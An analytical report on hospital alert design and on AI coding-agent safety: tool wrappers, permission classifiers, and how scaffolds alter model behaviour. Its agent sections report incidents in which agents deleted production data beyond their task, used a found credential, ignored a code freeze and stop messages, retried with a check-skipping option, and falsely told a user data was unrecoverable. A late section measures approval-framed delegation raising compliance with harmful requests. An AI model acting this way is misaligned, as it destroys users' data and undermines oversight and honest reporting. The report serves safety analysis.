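Hospitals cannot safely copy each other's thresholds. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. All four had already trained the model on their own patients. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold, it would have detected fewer than 60% of its cases, and the software would not have signalled an error.

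No threshold can catch every case of sepsis. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, because such scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during that time, compared with 10% at Emory, so these patients never had a usable score. A hospital with a high percentage of such patients might gain more from faster blood tests than from a better model or a different threshold.

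Alert fatigue also makes the threshold harder to choose. Clinicians who see many needless alerts respond less to all alerts, including correct ones. Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis. A low threshold flags 80 of them, but also so many other people that staff act on only half the alerts, and 40 of the 100 get early treatment. A higher threshold flags 60, staff act on 90% of the alerts, and 54 get early treatment. Net benefit gives each false alarm a fixed weight, so it leaves out this effect unless the analyst counts only the cases on which staff would act. Tuttle and colleagues think clinicians could not sustain 24 false alerts for every true one, but the researchers ran the model silently and so could not observe how clinicians would respond.

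People in the same hospital may not agree on what a good alert is. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with people who design, manage and use alerts. Administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to safety incidents. Clinicians wanted it to change treatment and improve patients' health. Administrators can therefore be satisfied with an alert that everybody dismisses and that clinicians consider a failure. Whether such a system is misaligned depends on whose intentions count, and a hospital that records only whether its alerts fire will not notice the disagreement.

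### An alert that did not depend on a prediction

In tests of a sepsis model, the quality of the prediction and the design of the alert are hard to separate. A trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, largely avoids this problem. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, enrolled 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Their software applied the standard definition, which is based on creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove from the blood. Patients met the definition if their creatinine rose by 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest level of the past week. Only 11 of the patients did not have the condition, and they were enrolled because of laboratory errors.

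The software randomly assigned each patient to alerts or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared when a doctor or anyone else who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It had an option to add the condition to the patient's problem list and a link to an order set of blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans. After someone agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the software silenced the alert for that person for 48 hours. Each patient's alerts reached a median of seven people. In the usual-care group, the software recorded the same alerts without displaying them, so the groups differed only in what clinicians saw.

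The alerts changed what clinicians did only slightly. Within a day, 38.4% of patients in the alert group had an order for intravenous fluids, compared with 34.8% in the group without alerts, and slightly more had a urine test. Consultations with kidney specialists were equally common in both groups. The main outcome was whether, within 14 days, the injury got worse or the patient needed dialysis or died. This happened to 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

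The results were worse at the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients. There, 15.6% of patients with alerts died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of those without. Prediction error is an unlikely explanation, because the alert applied a standard definition to a blood test and the comparison group met the same definition. If the alerts caused the extra deaths, they did so by showing clinicians a correct finding.

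This is very uncertain. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. The difference in deaths is based on 92 deaths at two hospitals, which may differ from the other four in many ways besides teaching. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.31). Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients in each group died.

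There are also reasons to take the result seriously. The probability of so large a difference in deaths at these two hospitals by chance alone was 0.3%, before adjusting for the number of comparisons. Before the trial, 8.6% of similar patients at the two hospitals had died, the same as in the usual-care group, so the gap reflects unusually many deaths in the alert group. Wilson and colleagues describe the finding as a hypothesis for further research. It justifies a trial before a small hospital installs such an alert, but does not establish that these alerts cause deaths.

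The researchers found no mechanism that explained the deaths. They had suspected that the alerts led clinicians to give too much fluid, but differences in fluids did not account for the deaths. Neither did drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts, which they used to test for alert fatigue. They suggest that the pop-up may have distracted people from more urgent work, or that clinicians felt obliged to do something for fear of being sued. Teaching hospitals may also have more safeguards against mistakes such as wrong drug doses. These explanations are all guesses. The ethics boards had allowed the trial without patients' consent because everyone assumed that an informational alert carried minimal risk.

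### Alerts with a planned response

The kidney alert warned clinicians of a problem but gave no advice specific to the patient. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, from the same research group, later tested a more specific alert in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*. The alert flagged patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make the injury worse, and the trial included more than 5,000 people. According to MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022), clinicians stopped significantly more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. The subgroup benefit needs the same caution as the harm in the earlier trial. The change in prescribing is firmer evidence that a specific alert can lead to the intended action.

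At MetroHealth, Epic's sepsis model helped patients when its alerts went to both the treating clinician and a pharmacist. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, describes a randomised trial run in the emergency department before Epic had released the model's second version. For some patients, the clinician saw a warning flag in the record and the software automatically notified a pharmacist. The rest received standard care. Among the 598 patients with sepsis, the alerts cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The review also reports that the alerts raised the median number of days alive and out of hospital, over four weeks, from 22.5 to 24.1.

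The trade publication Hospital Healthcare adds that neither hospital deaths nor length of stay differed significantly. The results also cover only patients who had sepsis, so they exclude any harm from false alarms to other patients. Even so, a model that ranked patients poorly in Michigan was useful in Cleveland. A pharmacist who knows that a patient may need antibiotics can prepare them and press for an order, which shortens a delay that a pop-up on the doctor's screen does not.

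*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) tested a different Epic model at Stanford Hospital. This model predicts whether a patient will deteriorate for any reason. When the score reached 65, the software alerted both the patient's nurse and doctor and told them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The study estimated the effect by comparing patients whose scores peaked just above and just below the threshold. Patients who peak at 64 and 66 are about equally ill, but only a score of 66 sets off an alert, so a sudden drop in bad outcomes at 65 is probably an effect of the alert and the response to it.

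At the threshold, the alert reduced the share of patients who needed an emergency team or intensive care, or whose heart or breathing stopped, by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1 points. The researchers found no comparable drop in data from before the hospital introduced the alert, which supports their view that the alert caused it. The result was less robust when they included patients further from the threshold, and they found no significant effect on deaths. Staff also decide when to call an emergency team or move someone to intensive care, so some of the reduction may have come from the nurse and doctor dealing with problems themselves. That could be an improvement even if patients were just as ill.

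This method estimates the effect only for patients with scores close to 65. Gallo and colleagues suggest that an alert may be redundant for patients who are obviously very ill, and that there may be little for it to prevent in patients at low risk. A hospital could test this by changing the threshold in steps and repeating the comparison each time. Gallo and colleagues also stress that they tested the model, the alert and the meeting together, so they cannot tell which part helped.

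Elsewhere, a planned response has had more modest effects. At two children's emergency departments, an alert prompted nurses to call a meeting about possible sepsis. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model (2025)* reports that children received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner than before the alert was introduced, and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the difference for antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, but this could easily be due to chance. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care may also have contributed.

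*Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* observes that early-warning tools have often failed to improve patients' health. It attributes the success of one exception, the Advance Alert Monitor, partly to dedicated monitoring teams and fixed follow-up procedures. The MetroHealth and Stanford results fit that explanation. Both hospitals sent the alert to more than one person and had decided on the response in advance.

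However, the kidney trial also differs from them in how treatable the condition is. Doctors have effective treatments for sepsis, and delay makes them less effective. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so even a well-designed response would have helped patients less. To separate the two explanations, a hospital would have to send the same alert for the same disease with and without a planned response.

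## Tool wrappers and permission checks in AI agents

When a coding agent's model outputs a request to delete a folder, software between the model and the files identifies the folder, supplies the access rights and checks whether to go ahead. A fault in any of these steps can turn a sensible request into a harmful action. The deletion may happen within a second, before anyone has seen the request, whereas a hospital alert has no effect until a clinician responds.

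Suppose a programmer asks an agent to free some disk space. The model responds with a tool call to delete an unneeded folder named "old builds". The steps below vary somewhat between products.

| Step | What the software does | How this request could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Turns the model's text into a command | It drops the quotation marks and deletes two other folders, "old" and "builds" |
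| Default values | Fills in whatever the request leaves out | It looks for the folder in a different project |
| Credentials | Supplies the access rights | It uses an administrator's account, so a mistake in an earlier step can reach any file |
| Permission check | Lets the command run or blocks it | The programmer approves the folder's name without seeing its full location |
| Execution | Runs the command | It deletes the folder permanently instead of moving it to the bin |
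| Retry | Repeats a command that seems to have failed | The first attempt worked, and the second deletes a new folder with the same name |
| Report | Returns the result to the model | It omits an error message, so the model carries on as if the folder were gone |

Faults in this software are common. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) analysed more than 3,800 publicly reported bugs in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Of these, 37.6% affected the tool-calling stage and 25% the command-execution stage. Most were probably annoying rather than dangerous, since the most common symptoms were connection errors, terminal problems and failed commands. The bugs were reported where developers maintain the software around the models, so the study cannot show how often the models themselves are at fault.

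### Wrong paths and wrong defaults

In November 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity tried to clear a project's cache (a folder of temporary files) but deleted everything on the user's D: drive. AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* gives the command as "rmdir /s /q d:\". The "/s" deletes everything inside the folder, and the "/q" turns off the usual confirmation prompt. A news report in the AI Incident Database attributes the deletion to an error in parsing the path, but that explanation comes from the agent's reading of its logs.

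It was reasonable to try to clear the cache. If the model wrote the full path and the wrapper cut it short, the wrapper was at fault. If the model wrote "d:\" itself, the mistake was the model's. In either case, a wrapper that refused to delete the root of a drive would have prevented the damage.

A wrong default can be harder to spot because the command may look correct. According to Fortune (2026), a developer named Grigorev lost his production system to an agent that should only have been cleaning up duplicates. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered his data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He later wrote that he had removed the safety checks himself by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

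Models also guess at missing details. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else. Unlike in Grigorev's case, where the setup gave the automation false information, this mistake came from the model's own guess. A wrapper could block such guesses by accepting only an exact job number that belongs to the user.

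### Credentials and execution

The same command can do more damage when it runs with broader access rights. In December 2025, Amazon engineers used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes to a cloud service. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* says Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon attributed the outage to a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and said it affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but the employee had broader permissions than expected.

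Amazon argues that the same incident could have happened with any developer tool. That is fair as far as access rights go, but it doesn't explain why this tool deleted an environment. The company's additional safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which changes the decision layer.

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, and its hosting company, Railway, have both published detailed accounts of a deletion in April 2026. PocketOS was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, so it searched for an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web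 domains, but it also gave permission to delete production data. The agent sent Railway one request, which deleted the database in nine seconds.

The model's request was unreasonable, because nobody had asked it to delete anything and it was guessing that the deletion would affect only the test environment. But Railway's software determined how much harm the guess did. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the company has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the recovery window covered only deletions made through the website.

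Crane says every Railway token had full authority and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. In both accounts, the token could do far more than its purpose required. PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the data. If the delay had already been in place, the same request from the same model would have left two days to undo the deletion.

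### Retries and reports

Repeating a failed request is harmless when an agent is reading a file, but repeating a payment request can charge a customer twice if the first payment went through and only the confirmation got lost. Wrappers usually prevent this by giving each request a unique number and ignoring repeats. When the model decides how to retry, it may also change the request. In another of Anthropic's examples, a command to release new software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

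After a tool runs, the agent needs an accurate report of what happened. In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI tried to create a folder and move a user's files into it. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. All but one of the files were lost. Moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can give the file the folder's name instead, so each file may replace the one before it.

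If the wrapper passed on a clear error message, the model misread it, but a missing or ambiguous message would make the wrapper part of the cause. A wrapper could also have checked that the folder existed before moving anything.

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app in July 2025 with an agent from the coding company Replit. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which the agent was not to change anything. The agent told him it could not restore the data, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his later post saying that the rollback worked after all.

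The main fault in the decision layer was that the app had only one database. Lemkin had assumed that the development and live versions used separate databases, so he didn't expect commands from a development session to reach live data. The code freeze also existed only as text in the conversation, and Replit's software had no way to enforce it. The agent broke the freeze again within seconds after Lemkin publicly complained about this.

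After some database queries came back empty, the model issued destructive commands that nobody had requested. It had been given repeated instructions to the contrary, some in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent, when questioned, admitted to panicking. Because the model produced this explanation afterwards, it is weak evidence of why the model issued the commands. The instructions and the commands themselves are better evidence that the model failed to do as it was told.

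It is harder to assign responsibility for the false statement about recovery. SaaStr says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, which is a fault in the decision layer. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. But even without documentation, the model could have answered that it didn't know.

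Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several fixes, all to the decision layer. The company separated the two databases, improved the rollback system, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a mode in which the agent plans without making changes. According to Replit's current documentation, the setting DATABASE_URL, which determines the database a program uses, points to the development database during the agent's sessions. The published app uses a setting with the same name but a different value.

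Today, the same destructive command would therefore normally delete only development data. Live data was lost only because the model issued the command and the database was shared. The model would still have been at fault for ignoring the freeze even if no data had been lost. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze.

### Rules, people and classifiers

Claude Code's permission checks use fixed rules, human approval and a classifier, and each fails in its own way.

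An allow rule names a kind of command that may run without approval. It is fast and predictable, but it matches a command's wording rather than its effect. A rule for a code formatter permits little beyond formatting, while a rule for any command that starts with "python" permits almost everything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which permit nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

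Human reviewers can use knowledge that no rule contains, but they tire of being asked, much as clinicians tire of alerts. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but this doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were harmless. When Claude presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. They probably read plans more closely, but they may also reject a plan because it is a poor solution rather than a dangerous one.

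In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier does most of this reviewing. Tools that can only read or search run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked because users can compare them with earlier versions and undo them, though this justification is weaker for work not yet saved to the version history. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study that compares approval methods, kept this exemption when it ran auto mode. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier unless a narrow rule already covers them. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, such as the one for Python, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the check.

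### How the classifier decides

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The classifier therefore has less context. If the agent tries to delete job "abc123" and the user never mentioned it, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up.

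Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The table compares the classifier's quick first pass alone with both passes together.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
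|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass can release a flagged action but cannot catch one that the first pass missed, so adding it can only increase the misses. These figures imply that it released about 95% of the harmless actions the first pass had flagged and 11% of the dangerous ones.

Whether the second pass is worth adding depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one in 1,000 actions is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second pass prevents about 809 needless blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. Using the first pass alone would be better only if missing a dangerous action were roughly 780 times as bad as a needless block. Deleting a customer database may well be that bad, but deleting a scratch file almost certainly isn't. A needless block usually does little harm, because the classifier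 returns its reason and the agent looks for another way. But hundreds of needless blocks could lead users to switch the check off.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to correct such errors by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

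### How misses add up

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which got through, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused at the time or that someone flagged later. It leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

A miss rate that seems tolerable for one action grows quickly over several. If each dangerous attempt has a probability m of passing, and the attempts are independent, then

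probability that at least one of k attempts passes = 1 − (1 − m)^k

With m = 0.17 and five attempts, this is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. At the ends of the confidence interval, it is 38% and 83%.

Claude Code limits repeated attempts by asking the user to step in after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session. But under the same assumption, there is a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts would pass before the limit took effect.

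Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that has misclassified a vague request as consent will probably do so again a minute later. If all five attempts passed or failed together, the chance that any would pass would be only 17%, but then all five would. The expected number of dangerous actions that get through is 0.85 whether the attempts are independent or all have the same outcome. To reduce that number, engineers have to lower the miss rate or give the agent fewer chances to attempt dangerous actions, for instance by withholding credentials it doesn't need.

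These figures describe the first published version of the classifier. Anthropic later strengthened it after adversarial tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and the share of test attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were synthetic and deliberately malicious, so these rates aren't comparable with the 17% for an agent's well-meant mistakes.

### Testing people outside their own projects

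Of the 1,053 planted commands in Anthropic's August 2026 study, the human testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

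The testers also blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Unless the vendor placed the command at random, the later group may include a larger share of people who click quickly.

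The testers were not working on their own code, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. A developer who knows that a certain database holds customer records might notice its name in a command, while a tester would have no reason to. But developers at work have deadlines and may trust their agent after months of use. The study is good evidence that people can approve clearly dangerous commands when prompts come in a long stream, but it doesn't show that developers block only 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own projects.

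The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have favored the classifier. It is known to be weak at judging whether a user has consented to something, and the person who gave the instruction can clearly judge that better. The reported results leave out how often testers blocked harmless commands, so they don't allow a full comparison of errors like the one for the classifier's two passes.

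Data from real projects support the same conclusion but have different weaknesses. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or type of work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage for auto mode would be lower even if the mode did not prevent any harm.

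When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic has since made it the default on most individual and team plans, but still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the study, because reviewing one important change with full attention is very different from answering the fiftieth prompt in a test.

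## How an agent scaffold changes what the same model does

Permission checks act on a request after the model has made it. The rest of the scaffold affects which requests the model makes, because it supplies everything the model reads. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each turn of the agent's loop the scaffold assembles a new input from standing instructions, the user's messages and the results of earlier steps.

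Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a shared folder but keep anything the legal team needs. The scaffold might drop the condition when it summarises the conversation. It might pass the job to a second model with a note that someone has already approved the deletions. Or it might use one call to list old files and another to delete them, without including the condition in the second call. In each case, the same model could delete a file it would have kept if it had read the whole request.

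### Context compaction and Summer Yue's inbox

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, many scaffolds replace the older part with a summary, a step called context compaction. A language model usually writes the summary and must predict what will matter later. Shortening a list of a thousand emails to one line may do little harm, but losing a short instruction such as "ask me first" can affect everything the agent does afterward.

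Long sessions may need many compactions. If each summary keeps an instruction with probability r, independently of the others, the instruction survives k compactions with probability r^k. With r = 0.98, it has about a 67% chance of surviving 20 compactions. Once a summary drops the instruction, later summaries cannot restore it unless the scaffold also keeps a copy elsewhere, such as in a file it adds to every input.

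In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that an agent had started deleting her email. She was using OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes the initiative. The agent had worked well on a small "toy" inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In her posts, quoted by Willison (2026), she explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction.

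Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear old messages while she tells it to stop. She sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the last in capital letters. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was on.

The instruction, the commands and the ignored messages are in her posts and screenshots. The extent of the damage is less certain. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) refers only to an attempt to delete them. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says its reporters could not independently verify what happened to the inbox.

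The cause is also uncertain. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), a summary of the same report, presents compaction as what Yue believes happened and suggests that the agent may have gone back to its instructions for the toy inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, the agent partly remembered the order. If so, the model may have read some version of it and carried on anyway. A record of the model's exact input before the first deletion would show whether the scaffold had removed the order or the model had disregarded it.

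Compaction before the deletions cannot explain why the agent ignored the messages Yue sent during them. The scaffold may have held her messages until the current run finished, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. A stop button that ended the program directly would have worked in either case. A permission check on deletions would have applied whether or not the compaction summary kept her instruction.

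Yue had tested the agent on a toy inbox before trusting it, but that inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction. If her explanation is right, the test never ran the step that failed. A realistic test would need a history long enough for the scaffold to summarise it, preferably several times.

### Dividing a question among several calls

Yue's experience was a single session with no comparison. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which six models answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The October version of the study covers 60,112 scored answers on four safety benchmarks. These benchmarks test for social bias, repetition of common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and the ability to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

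| Set-up | How it answers a question | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | One call to the model | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, for up to five rounds | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second call criticises the answer, and the first model may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | One call splits the question, "worker" calls answer the parts, and a final call combines the answers | 68.6% |

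ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the overall score by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided in advance to treat scores less than two points apart as practically equivalent, and both scaffolds met that criterion. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

The ReAct result applies to a very limited agent. Its tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the question itself. The scaffold called the model again only if the model used one of these tools, which happened in about a quarter of the runs with usable records. An agent that reads web pages or edits files would encounter much more that could change its behaviour.

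The multi-agent average hides changes in opposite directions. On the misconceptions benchmark, the share of true answers rose from 83.5% to 87.6%. On the bias benchmark, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions whose accompanying passage contained the answer rather than leaving it open.

For map-reduce, Gringras traced what each call received. Most of the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which include the answer options. In a sample of 150 runs with three of the models, the options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the first call, which splits the question, but in only eight of the 423 inputs to the workers. They appeared again in 75 of the 150 inputs to the final call, which received the original question along with the workers' answers. On multiple-choice questions, the workers were therefore usually answering an open question, and the final call had to match their answers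 to options the workers had not seen.

Gringras then added the options to every worker's input and tested five models on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
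| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the total loss, but the share was 91% for Opus and zero for Llama. The repair also included an instruction for workers to consider the options, which may explain some of the recovery. Still, the result is good evidence that much of the loss on these questions came from the scaffold removing information.

A separate experiment gave each of three workers the whole question and combined their answers in a fourth call. On multiple-choice questions, this produced 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100, the same number as using the model directly. Making several calls and combining the results therefore did not by itself lower the overall score.

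### Opposite effects on sycophancy

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average share rose by only 0.4 points, so a developer who relied on it would miss both changes.

Each of these questions describes a person and their views before asking for an opinion. When Opus split the question, about half of its sets of sub-questions mentioned the person's politics, values or stated opinions. It resisted agreeing with the person in 18.7% of those cases and in 46.0% of the others, the latter being close to its rate when asked directly. Llama mentioned such details only about a quarter of the time. Opus may have increased the pressure to agree by repeating the person's views to its workers.

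Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions with and without such details may differ in other ways. The final call also included the full description of the person in both cases. To test the explanation, a researcher could delete those details from the sub-questions and run the final call again.

### Effects of the test and effects of the scaffold

Changing a question's format can alter a safety score even without a scaffold. In another experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

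| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The question format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic on multiple-choice questions, scoring 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus did better than GPT-5.2 on open questions, 75.0% to 60.0%.

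Part of each gap between the multiple-choice and open-ended scores may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen letter, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The gaps therefore do not measure how much safer a model becomes when it answers freely. The general-knowledge score fell in the open-ended format, so the judge was not lenient about everything, but it could still have been lenient about bias or sycophancy.

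Part of the 7.3-point loss under map-reduce is therefore specific to the test, since ordinary open questions have no answer options to drop. But users do attach lists of permitted actions, exceptions and conditions to their requests, and a scaffold that drops answer options could drop these too. The experiment did not measure how often scaffolds do this.

Missing options cannot explain the changes under map-reduce on the refusal benchmark, which consists of open requests. Splitting the request made Llama 4 less safe, lowering its refusal rate for harmful requests from 94.4% to 83.2%. GPT-5.2 became more useful because it wrongly refused only 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%. The benchmark's overall score rose by 8.4 points, partly because it contains three times as many harmless requests as harmful ones.

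The study's history shows how easily measurement errors can be mistaken for scaffold effects. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about an earlier version, reported a format gap of 16.2 points on the bias benchmark, compared with 4.8 in the October version. The post also concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The October version omits that claim because its experiments cannot separate the effect of format from other effects of splitting. Gringras also discarded 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro after finding that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them.

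### Instructions within the scaffold

A scaffold can also change an answer without removing anything from the question. Gringras tested three scaffolds that each made four calls and differed only in how insistently they told the model to check its answer. On the bias benchmark, the mildest wording changed accuracy by less than four points for each of the six models. The most insistent instruction to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. In many of the new errors, the model answered that there wasn't enough information when the passage contained it. The share of such answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%.

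On the misconceptions benchmark, an equally insistent instruction to look for misconceptions improved all six models, by up to 18.7 points. A review step can therefore correct mistakes on one task and introduce them on another. The scaffolds made the same number of calls, so the wording caused the difference between them.

Other scaffolds use a planner, a model that turns the user's request into steps, and an executor, a model that carries them out. The executor may never receive the user's words. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, measured how this affects compliance with harmful requests. They wrote 30 such requests, along with versions reworded as routine office or technical work, and ran each three times under five conditions. In two conditions, the executor's instructions stated that the planner had "validated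 and approved" the task.

| What the executor received | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 35.6% |
| Reworded request | 64.4% | 25.6% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Plan for the reworded request | 41.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 41.1% |
| Same kind of plan, presented as approved | 43.3% | 8.9% | 38.9% | 56.7% |
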